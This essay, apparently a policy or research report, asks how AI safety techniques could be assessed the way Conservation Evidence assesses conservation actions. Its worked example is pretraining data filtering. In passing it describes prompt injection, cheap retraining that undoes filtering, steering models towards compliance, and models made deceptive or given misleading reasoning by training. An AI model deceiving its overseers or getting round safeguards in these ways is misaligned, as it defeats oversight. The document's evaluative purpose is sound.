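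More access has not always meant more published evidence. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust its judgement on the missing parts. METR had seen much less for the October review of misalignment risk. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

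Some people doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

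The objection about authority seems right. METR can criticise a decision but can't stop a model's release, and it depends on Anthropic for access. The objection about closeness is harder to judge from outside. METR has published several conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown, but nobody can tell how a more distant reviewer would have judged the same evidence. As for staffing, METR should be able to hire more people, since it announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

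A law could make outside access less dependent on a developer's consent, for example by giving a regulator the right to test new models. The regulator would mainly need to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and it could do that without learning which safeguards worked. To learn that, evaluators would also need the right to request versions of a model with a particular safeguard removed. Other developers and researchers would benefit only if the evaluators could publish their results, including results for safeguards that failed.

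## What evidence syntheses does AI safety already have?

AI safety researchers have produced lists of proposed safeguards, a survey of experts, several literature reviews and a large international report. Nobody appears to have collected the test results for safety techniques in the way a Conservation Evidence synopsis does for conservation measures.

Suppose an official is deciding whether to require developers to filter dangerous biological information out of their training data. The official needs to know how much filtering reduces the danger and how good the evidence is. The existing syntheses answer only part of this.

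### Lists of proposals

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 13 documents that propose ways to reduce risks from AI. Most come from governments, standards bodies and research groups, and one is a California bill. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extracted 831 proposals and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Entries | Share | Examples |
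|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing, data governance, monitoring after release |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Board risk committees, protection for whistleblowers |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Incident reports, access for outside researchers |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Protection against theft of a model, alignment training |
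| Not classified | 16 | 2% | "Avoiding hype" |

Operational processes come first because the documents propose them most often, but that is not evidence that they reduce risk. People may repeat a proposal because it is cheap, familiar or hard to object to. Similarly, counting how many British reserve plans relied on traditional land management could not have shown whether grazing helped the meadows.

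The count also depends on how finely each document divides its advice. Two government documents, one American and one British, supply 45% of the entries, while the Californian bill supplies 10. The documents also draw on one another. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) takes many of its 27 measures from earlier lists, including a British government list, and the MIT team counted entries from both that paper and the British list.

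Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency doesn't necessarily reflect importance or use, and they did not assess whether any of the proposals work. Alignment training, for example, has only 9 entries, yet an earlier version of the scan, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), called such work fundamental to preventing catastrophic risks. Testing and auditing has 127 entries, the most of any subcategory, but tests mainly reveal dangers that someone still has to address.

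The MIT database could still save work. A Conservation Evidence synopsis begins with a list of actions, and the database is a good start on one for AI. Many entries would first need to specify which risk the action should reduce. Four of the 13 documents do not link their proposals to risks.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to follow the scan with a full systematic review of frameworks that propose mitigations. That should produce a more complete list of mitigations without showing which ones work. The team had hoped AI assistants would do much of the extraction, but the assistants available in 2025 missed some proposals, merged others and invented a few, so people had to check everything. Newer models may well do better, but anyone using them to build a database of tests should run the same check.

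### A survey of experts

Asking experts gives a verdict much faster than collecting studies does. Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts how strongly they agreed that each of the 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and threats to public safety such as biological weapons.

The experts favored most of the measures they were shown. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that sharing reports of safety incidents would be effective. The figures were 62–87% for outside audits before release and 51–84% for filtering a model's inputs and outputs. At least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible.

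These percentages measure agreement, not the size of an effect. If nine in ten experts say that incident reports reduce a risk, they could be right and the reduction could still be tiny.

Conservation panels score only actions whose tests have been summarised, and they rate their certainty separately. Uuk and colleagues did not show their experts the sources behind the measures or ask for a separate certainty score. Respondents could answer "I don't know", but they could also rate an untested measure highly, and readers could not tell it apart from a well-tested one.

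This probably helps explain why the results look so much more positive than the scores for protecting birds from predators, where most actions were rated "unknown effectiveness". The difference doesn't show that AI safeguards work better than fences do for protecting birds.

The instructions also favored the measures. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that developers implemented it well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This let the experts focus on the merits of each idea, but the official cannot assume any of these things. The assumptions rule out failures like Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a classifier.

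Only a quarter of the 303 people invited to the survey took part. Industry staff made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of those who answered, so the survey may have missed practical objections. It also dates from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. It is now mostly a record of what experts believed in 2024, though it could help researchers choose which popular but untested measures to test first.

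### Literature reviews

Literature reviews get closer to the evidence, since many of the papers they cover contain tests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers to find out which risks researchers study and what methods they propose. The papers were found by searching two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and following citations from 11 influential papers. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", such as when a program misclassifies images because some of its training examples were mislabeled.

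The review supports its main argument, that AI safety includes much ordinary engineering as well as work on the risk of human extinction. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the methods by type and did not compare how well they worked. They also ended their search in November 2023 and left out most preprints, the unreviewed papers in which much AI safety research first appears. Even a systematic search may not show which techniques work, because the reviewers may have asked a different question.

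Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later made a much larger map. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analysed 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics. One person used the titles and abstracts to label each paper by risk and by strategy for reducing it. The map shows what researchers write about, but a paper on data filtering could get the same label whether it tested filtering or only recommended it.

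In the same study, a language model scored how far each AI safety or AI ethics paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% of papers fell into the group with little or no engagement. A reviewer who searched for tests only in the usual AI safety venues could therefore miss relevant ones by ethics researchers.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) came closer to the procedures conservation reviewers use. They followed PRISMA, a set of rules from medicine for reporting how a systematic review was done. They found 2,734 records, removed 527 duplicates, read 389 studies at source or in full, and kept 373. They mainly examined whether tests of AI models measure what they are supposed to, so the review is more useful for judging tests than for choosing between techniques.

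They did not calculate a combined effect because the studies used different benchmarks, attackers and ways of judging success. The number of attempts shows how much such differences can matter. If an attack gets past a safeguard with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 5% chance of success. A team that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 5%, a team that allows 10 will report about 40%, and a team that allows 100 will report over 99%. Although all three tested the same safeguard against the same attack, an average of their results would mean very little.

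If every team reported the number of attempts, a reviewer could compare their results fairly. Ulurmak and Kurban recorded this number where they could, along with the model under attack, the attacker's access and the method of judging success. For defences, they recorded both the gain in safety and any loss of usefulness. They also chose not to count studies for and against, a practice the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence advises against.

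The review still has weaknesses by the Collaboration's standards. Its protocol is available only on request, and the reviewers leave independent screening by a second person to future updates. PRISMA makes such weaknesses easier to see but doesn't remove them.

Conservation panels can score an action even when the studies of it measured different things. An AI panel could score data filtering in a similar way, but it would need a summary of every test of data filtering, which none of these reviews provides.

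Field guides to technical AI safety can help people find tests of safety interventions, because they list research programmes, the people working on them and their recent papers. They can cover hundreds of papers in a year because their compilers spend little time on each programme (about two hours in one case). This is enough time to describe the work but not to appraise it.

### The International AI Safety Report

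Governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It comes closest to giving the official an answer because it briefly assesses each of 17 technical safeguards. Six of them are below, with the number of works the summary cites for each benefit.

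| Safeguard | Benefit | Limitation | Works cited for the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Can help to produce models that lack harmful capabilities | Filters make errors and are hard to apply to huge datasets | 1 |
| Training on human feedback | Effective at teaching good behaviour | Can make a model flattering or deceptive | 1, industry-affiliated |
| Training against known attacks | Effective at making a model resist misuse | Weaknesses remain | 1 |
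| "Unlearning", or training a model to suppress certain knowledge | Targets particular harmful capabilities | May not last, and may affect other abilities | 2 |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Very effective against accidents and misuse | Needs extra computing power, and some attacks get through | 1 |
| Monitoring the model's written reasoning | Effective at revealing flawed reasoning | Can be unreliable, and training can make the reasoning misleading | 1, industry-affiliated |

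Bengio and colleagues mark every industry-affiliated reference with an asterisk. A reference counts as industry-affiliated if an AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. The asterisks let readers see where a favourable assessment depends on a developer's own research. Conservation Evidence could usefully copy this practice.

The summary doesn't rate the certainty of its assessments or give the size of any effect. The official would learn that filtering training data can be useful, and the fuller discussion cites four works as evidence that it is effective against some unwanted capabilities. But the official would not learn how much less dangerous a filtered model is or how strong the tests behind the claim are.

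Readers also have to trust the writers' choice of sources. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the 2025 edition's writers did not require peer review, but used their own judgement to select work for its originality, its impact, and its openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. That is reasonable for a report covering topics from cyberattacks to jobs. But originality and impact are awkward criteria for judging techniques, because a careful repeat of an earlier test that finds no benefit may have neither. A search that followed a published plan would make such a study harder to overlook.

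Even this international effort depends partly on evaluations by AI developers. Bengio and colleagues include a graph, based on developers' figures, of "prompt injection" attacks, which hide instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within 10 attempts fell but remained fairly high. The graph compares newer models with older ones, a before-after design, so it cannot show which safeguard caused the improvement, or whether the models simply became better at recognising tricks.

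The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says, in the foreword to the second update to its 2025 edition, that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between uses. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

The International AI Safety Report also dates quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then. The organisers introduced shorter updates between editions because a single annual report could not keep up, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). A database with a separate entry for each technique would be easier to keep current than a broad narrative report, since a new test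 of data filtering, for example, would change only one entry.

### Proposals for better syntheses

People who want better syntheses for AI have borrowed ideas from medicine, international development and climate science, but no published proposal appears to cite Conservation Evidence.

Bommasani distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a scientific consensus about what it shows. Many researchers and companies generate evidence and a few groups synthesise it, but when Bommasani wrote, AI policy had no established process for forming a consensus. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, take on this task, using lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's authors meet repeatedly to discuss the evidence. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities and publish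 dissenting comments.

The Conservation Evidence team synthesises studies first and then asks a panel to judge each intervention. In AI safety, Uuk and colleagues collected expert opinion without first giving the experts a synthesis of the tests, while Ulurmak and Kurban synthesised studies but did not ask a panel to judge each technique. A panel that tried to reach consensus on AI safeguards today would have to rely heavily on its members' impressions, so the synthesis should come first.

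Researchers have little incentive to write evidence syntheses. Bommasani notes that the AI community gives reviews less prestige than new findings, and that the call for papers for NeurIPS, which received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, doesn't mention reviews. NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for funding. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, but a panel judging companies' own safeguards would need stricter rules than one discussing policy in general.

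People interested in AI safety have discussed a more modest idea online, an evidence map, which they call an evidence gap map. One mock-up, with invented evidence ratings, had policies such as taxes, subsidies and treaties as rows and drivers of AI progress (data, algorithms and computing power) as columns. One reader replied that such maps work best where a field has agreed on the outcomes it wants, and was unsure what those would be in AI safety.

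That objection is stronger against a single overall verdict than against a map. Conservationists don't agree on one outcome either, and their maps give each outcome its own column. A map of AI safeguards could have columns for harmful answers, successful attacks and harmless requests that the model refuses. People who disagree about which column matters most could still see which cells are empty. But they would have to agree on what counts as a harmful answer, or the studies in that column would not be comparable.

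An evidence map needs published tests, and a planned journal for AI alignment may help a little. Its organisers intend to pay reviewers and to publish a short guide by the reviewers with each accepted paper, explaining whom the paper is for, what it contributes and what its caveats are. Like the paragraphs in a Conservation Evidence synopsis, these guides would let readers judge a study quickly.

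But the organisers plan to start with mainly theoretical work, which they think existing conferences serve badly, and do not intend to support replications of experiments at first. They also gave low priority to accepting experiments based on their design before the results are known, a practice that makes failures more likely to be published. They reasoned that unpublished failures are less of a problem for theoretical work, which is fair for the papers they have in mind. A team that carefully tested a data filter and found no benefit would probably have to publish the result elsewhere.

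## What would an evidence entry for one AI safety technique look like?

The official deciding whether to require data filtering needs the kind of entry a warden can look up in Conservation Evidence. Since August 2025, researchers have published enough tests of data filtering to write one.

### The question

Reviewers would start by fixing the question:

- population: language models that a developer trains from scratch
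- intervention: removing documents about dangerous biology or chemistry from the training text
- comparison: a model of the same design, trained on the same amount of text without the filter
- outcomes: how much the model knows about the removed subject, how much it knows after someone has tried to restore that knowledge, and how well it does everything else

There is a good reason to ask about each subject separately, though the official might prefer a broader question about filtering out anything harmful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge. An average across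 both would hide this difference, just as an average across mainlands and islands can in a review of predator control.

The first outcome is a surrogate measure. The two tests that fit the question best both use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about facts close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. A model with a low score lacks those facts but could still help an attacker.

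### The two closest tests

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

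The unfiltered model answered 43.0% of the dangerous biology questions correctly and the filtered one 35.4%, where guessing would score 25%. In a harder version, where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. The filtered model also scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. A gentler filter used a second program in its final stage to recheck the flagged documents, and let about half of them back in. The model trained with that filter lost only 0.1 points on MMLU and did about as badly on the biology questions as the first filtered model.

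Anthropic published its own test in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to recognise material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and used it to remove that material from the pretraining data. They compared pairs of models that differed only in the filter. Accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisy.

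Anthropic describes its 2.9-point drop as a 33% reduction. The calculation ignores the part of the score that a model could get by guessing:

share removed = (unfiltered score − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − 25).

By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of the knowledge on the multiple-choice questions and all of it on the harder version. These shares are easier to compare than raw scores, but they are unreliable when the unfiltered model scores only slightly better than guessing. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the share removed could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

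Both teams also built their filters with material related to the WMDP test. O'Brien and colleagues took their list of terms from scientific papers, including some used to write the test questions. Chen and colleagues compared candidate filters on artificial documents that a model produced by answering WMDP questions. Either filter may therefore remove more of what WMDP covers than of dangerous knowledge in general, so the test results may overstate how well it works.

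Chen and colleagues tried three filters at various levels of strictness, and their headline figure comes from the best filter at one chosen level. They also report that one version failed. It added a check by a much stronger model, which had been the best at sorting the artificial documents. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A developer who had relied on the sorting test would have picked a filter that didn't work.

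Only O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge. Retraining the filtered models on the removed subject improved them, but they stayed well below the unfiltered model even after more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood. When the relevant information was in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered model did, so filtering offers little protection where a model can look the information up. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material helped against information supplied in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied information together.

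### Later tests, including unfavourable ones

Later researchers have mostly used harmless subjects as stand-ins or tested specialised biological models. Conservation reviewers face a similar choice when no one has studied a rare bird but several studies cover a common relative. Reviewers in either field can include this indirect evidence in an entry if they name the substitute.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as the stand-in. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens (words or parts of words). Removing tokens did less damage to related knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. When they later taught the models to refuse medical questions, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

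Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, promoted a rival technique that confines a subject to one part of the model and then deletes that part. They removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. For any given loss of other knowledge, their technique removed more biology than filtering did, though it needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. They argue that filters inevitably miss some documents, and that larger models may learn a lot from the few that remain. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related technique on virology and other subjects, and found that filtering did much worse when only some of the dangerous text was labelled.

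The most discouraging results come from biological models, which learn from protein or gene sequences instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. The filtered models got worse at predictions about viruses but did about as well on other proteins. But most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. Retraining then restored nearly all the lost ability for under $80 of computing.

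In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2, a genome model that another group had trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. They recovered some of the missing ability to model these viruses by retraining, and found signs of it inside the model even without retraining. The ability didn't always extend to more distantly related viruses, so leaving those genomes out still had some effect.

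The table gives the remaining details. In the last two rows, the correlation measures how well a model ranks mutations by their effect, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Study | Who ran it, and their stake | Models | Compared with | Result | Cost to useful abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | EleutherAI, which promotes open models; UK AI Security Institute; Oxford | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Unfiltered twin | Biology questions: 43.0% to 35.4% | 1.7 points of general knowledge |
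| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic, which sells models | Language, "medium" | Unfiltered twin | Weapons questions: 33.7% to 30.8% | None significant; mathematics unclear |
| Rathi and Radford | One author at Anthropic and Stanford, one independent | Language, 61 million to 1.8 billion | Unfiltered twin | Largest model learned medicine as if with 1/30 of the computing (documents removed) or 1/7,000 (tokens removed) | Slight loss in biology |
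| Shilov and colleagues | Anthropic's fellowship programme and others, promoting a rival technique | Language, 254 million | The rival technique | Filtering removed less biology at equal cost | More than the rival for the same removal |
| Roland and colleagues | AE Studio, with Anthropic staff, promoting a cheaper substitute | Language, 26 million to 5 billion | Unfiltered twin | On one removed story topic, as if after 65% of normal training | Other topics, as if after 96% |
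| Maiwald and colleagues | Oxford, SecureBio, UK AI Security Institute; no product to sell | Protein, 8 million to 3 billion | Unfiltered twin | Correlation for viruses fell by 0.124 in the largest model | Little or none |
| Wei and colleagues | Scale AI, Princeton, SecureBio and others; had not made the model | Genome, 7 billion | A different unfiltered model | Correlation of 0.034, rising to 0.164 after retraining | Outside the test's scope |

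O'Brien (2026), one of the technique's main advocates, worries that *Deep Ignorance* "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering", and now says that filtering alone can't secure a model whose weights anyone can download. An entry should record a change of mind like this beside the original study, because readers who find only the 2025 paper will miss it.

### How the study designs translate

The six designs that Christie and colleagues compared all have equivalents in AI.

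| Field design | Equivalent AI test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| After-only | Test the filtered model alone | It may score badly because it is a weak model |
| Before-after | Compare it with the developer's previous, unfiltered model | Much else has changed between the two |
| Control-impact | Compare it with somebody else's unfiltered model | The two differ in design and training |
| BACI | Copy a finished model, treat one copy, give the other neutral training, and test both before and after | One pair may be unusual |
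| Randomised control-impact | Train several filtered and several unfiltered models from new random seeds | It costs a great deal for large models |
| Randomised BACI | Make several pairs of copies and repeat the BACI test with new random seeds | Chance differences remain if there are few pairs |

Wei and colleagues' comparison counts as control-impact because the unfiltered model they used for reference had a different design and was trained on proteins instead of genomes. In the other six studies, the researchers compared models of the same design that they had trained themselves, a level of control few field researchers could achieve.

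A true BACI test of filtering is impossible because there is no model to measure before training begins. The design suits techniques that developers apply to a finished model, such as refusal training. Two copies of a model are identical, so the researcher knows they would have kept behaving alike without the technique, whereas the lapwing manager had to assume this about the wet and dry meadows.

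The untreated copy needs the same amount of training as the treated one, but on neutral material. Any further training changes a model, so a developer who trains one copy to refuse and leaves the other alone can't tell whether the refusal lessons or the extra training made the difference.

For filtering, the corresponding control is to remove the same amount of text at random. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, includes such a test. When the researchers retrained a model without the 10% of tokens that had contributed most to its knowledge of dangerous biology, its error on that subject rose by 0.062. When they removed a random 10% instead, the error rose by 0.003, so having less training text explains only about a twentieth of the increase.

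A random seed is a number that sets the random parts of training, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training documents. Two runs with different seeds produce slightly different models, even from the same data. Asking one pair of models 868 questions is like counting 868 nests across two islands, one with rats and one without, because the count may be precise but the comparison still covers only two islands.

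The size of this problem depends on how much luck there is in a training run. Let q be the chance error in one model's score from using a limited number of questions, and s the standard deviation between training runs. The standard error of the difference between one filtered and one unfiltered model is then

√(2(s² + q²)).

O'Brien and colleagues asked 868 multiple-choice questions, so q is about 1.7 percentage points. If s is 1 point, the 95% margin of error is roughly 5 points, and the 7.6-point drop they found is probably real. If s is 3 points, the margin is nearly 10 and the drop could be luck. (Both models answered the same questions, so the true margins are probably somewhat smaller.)

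Their appendix suggests that s is small for this test. They trained four models with different combinations of filters, and all four scored between 34.0% and 36.8%. But the same models ranged from 47.3% to 54.1% on a reading test, so small differences in training can affect other abilities substantially. They also had only one unfiltered model for comparison, and if it was unusually good at biology, all four filter combinations would look more effective than they are.

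Training more models would settle the matter. Roland and colleagues trained three tiny models of each kind in their experiment with children's stories. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model with one seed because of the cost, and say this makes them less confident about the differences between model sizes.

### What the published tests leave out

Chen and colleagues don't disclose the size of their models or the share of documents they removed. They don't explain whether their margin of 0.4 points covers differences between training runs. They also didn't test whether retraining could restore the knowledge, though they recommend doing so.

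There is almost no evidence on chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues filtered only biology, while Chen and colleagues reported a single score for chemical and other weapons combined. The official's rule might cover chemistry too, but none of these studies gives a separate result for chemistry. A careful reviewer would split the entry in two and mark the chemical half "no evidence found".

The largest gap concerns the models that people use. OpenAI's documentation for a model released in 2025 says the company filtered out hazardous biological knowledge. But according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, none of the developers who report filtering describe how they do it. Stella Biderman, one of the paper's authors, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies are secretive about training because of competition and copyright risks, and that few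 academic or nonprofit groups can afford this kind of research.

Some of the missing results may be unfavourable. O'Brien has mentioned negative findings from OpenAI that are hard to reconcile with the positive ones from EleutherAI and Anthropic, and has called for more open research. O'Brien also thinks the Chinese developer Moonshot's filtering had weak results on its private tests. Under Conservation Evidence's rules, a company's statement that it filters its data wouldn't count as a study, because it gives no measured effect. It would still be worth listing, so that readers know which companies use the technique without published evidence.

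### Scoring the entry

A conservation panel would now score the technique for effectiveness, certainty and harms, which here means damage to the model's useful abilities. The next table uses invented scores to show how the method works, and a real panel might well disagree with them. The categories come from applying conservation's usual thresholds to these scores.

| What the panel considers | Effectiveness | Certainty | Harms | Category |
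|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the tests, for small language models that nobody retrains | 65 | 50 | 10 | Likely to be beneficial |
| The same, without studies by AI companies' staff or fellows | 65 | 35 | 10 | Unknown effectiveness |
| The same, counting only independent evaluations | No score | 0 | No score | Unknown effectiveness |
| All the tests, for the largest models on sale | 65 | 25 | 10 | Unknown effectiveness |
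| All the tests, for small models that someone deliberately retrains | 25 | 50 | 10 | Unlikely to be beneficial |

The first row reflects several tests that agree on the direction of the effect. Most of them used matched models, but few runs were repeated and much of the evidence is indirect. If the panel were more worried about lost biology knowledge and scored harms at 20, the category would become "trade-off between benefit and harms".

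Excluding the company studies (Anthropic's own test and the three others that involved its staff or fellows) would leave O'Brien and colleagues' study as the only full test on language models. Filtering would stay in the "likely to be beneficial" category if a panel trusted that study enough to give a certainty of 40 instead of 35. No fixed standard determines which score is right. *What Works in Conservation* notes that what counts as "lots" of studies, or as a "well-designed" one, varies with the subject.

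It seems more sensible for a panel to lower its certainty according to each team's stake in the result than to count only independent evaluations. Every team that tested a language model had also built the filter and trained the model, so requiring independence would leave nothing to score, as with mirrors for scaring off nest predators. Excluding these studies seems too strict because Shilov and colleagues had more reason to make filtering look bad than good, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code so that others could check the work.

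The fourth row has low certainty because the evidence so far comes only from small models. The largest language model of known size in these tests has 6.9 billion parameters, and its developers deliberately stopped training it well short of the best models of that size. Three of the teams found that filtering had a larger effect as models grew, which is encouraging, but they tested nothing above 5 billion parameters.

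The last row matters most for models that anyone can download. Filtering makes retraining more expensive, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo even the protection in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that collecting such data could be the real obstacle, perhaps costing tens of thousands of dollars. A panel that accepted this suggestion might score effectiveness at 45, moving the category up to "likely to be beneficial".

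The official should therefore ask for at least two verdicts. Filtering looks like a useful extra safeguard for a model that users can reach only through the company's own service, but it would be a mistake to rely on filtering alone for a downloadable model.

### Extra fields and reporting standards

A conservation summary gives the place, years, species and study design. An entry on an AI technique needs further facts, and the two closest tests differ in how fully they report them.

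| Field | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of publication | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Model generation | Research models, weaker than the best of their size | Undisclosed |
| Who tested | The filter's designers | The filter's designers, at a company that sells models |
| Did the testers try to defeat the technique? | Yes, with hostile prompts and by altering the model | No |
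| Training runs for each version | One | Not stated |
| Who could repeat the test? | Anyone with enough computing power | Only Anthropic |

The question about defeating the technique has no close parallel in conservation. People who want dangerous information may well read about filters and change their plans, which rats can't do with research on traps. The official can learn from a score on ordinary questions how a filtered model treats ordinary users, but a score from a determined attack is more relevant to the risk. How reliable that score is depends on the attackers' effort, so the entry should also record how much time and skill they had.

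STREAM, a proposed standard published in 2025, covers how developers report tests for chemical and biological dangers when they release new models. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a specific threat, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how people scored on the same questions. If Chen and colleagues had followed STREAM, readers would know more about what a score of 30.8% means.

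STREAM is meant for judging how dangerous one model is, so it doesn't cover everything an entry on a technique needs. A developer could follow it and report that a filtered model scored 30%, and readers still wouldn't know what the model would have scored without the filter. An entry on the filter would also have to describe the comparison model, the number of training runs, any loss of useful abilities, and the versions of the filter that failed.

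If a developer has to withhold sensitive details, such as the list of filtered terms or the exact test questions, the entry could name an outside body that has seen them and record whether that body agrees with the developer's account.

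## Do results from one AI model hold for the next?

An entry on data filtering describes results from existing models, but the official's rule would mostly apply to models that developers have not yet trained. The official therefore needs to know how well the results will hold for those models (their external validity). Conservation managers have the same problem when they apply results from one place or species to another.

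### From one species or site to another

A manager who wants to protect a rare lizard will seldom find a study that tested an intervention on that species, in the same habitat, and measured the relevant outcome. Christie and colleagues argued in *Poor availability of context-specific evidence hampers decision-making in conservation* (2020) that these gaps make good decisions harder.

*Exploring gaps, biases, and research priorities in the evidence for reptile conservation actions* (Speight, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 707 studies in the Conservation Evidence synopsis on reptiles. The studies covered 508 species, about 5% of the roughly 10,400 in the analysis, and 42 of the 90 reptile families had no studies. Snakes, lizards and their close relatives make up 97% of reptile species but had only 0.035 studies per species, compared with 1.13 for turtles and tortoises. Researchers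 did 43% of the studies in the United States and 15% in Australia, but only 5% in Africa, which has 16% of the world's land reptiles.

Species at low risk of extinction had more studies than threatened ones, and species with more Wikipedia page views also had more studies. Speight and colleagues thought it unlikely that researchers were using common species as stand-ins for rare relatives, because many large groups had few studies or none. A more plausible explanation is that researchers study the animals that live near them. The team wants more research on when a result from one species or region applies to another, so that managers can judge how far to rely on such results.

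Old evidence is less of a problem in conservation than in AI, where developers replace their models every few months. The main searches for the reptile synopsis stopped at 2018, and managers can still use it. Wetlands change slowly and turtles hardly change at all, so a sound test of nest cages from the 1990s may still be a good guide, unless a new predator has arrived or the climate has shifted.

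### From one AI model to another

Researchers have tried some safety techniques on several models, with mixed results. One that worked on multiple models is SafeRemind, which inserts safety reminders into a model's written reasoning. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026), it improved safety scores for DeepSeek models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and for QwQ and AM-Thinking-v1.

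Activation steering became weaker as models grew. The technique changes a model's internal activity while it is running. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, compared this activity when a model refused a harmful request and when it complied, and used the difference to push the model towards refusing. They tested three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta had released in 2023, and fitted a curve to the results:

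peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42 × billions of parameters).

The curve gives an effect of about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any steady decline across three points, so this one is a poor guide to other sizes. At all three sizes, pushing a model towards complying worked better than pushing it towards refusing, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use steering as a safeguard. In the small models that Rathi and Radford tested, data filtering had a larger effect as model size increased.

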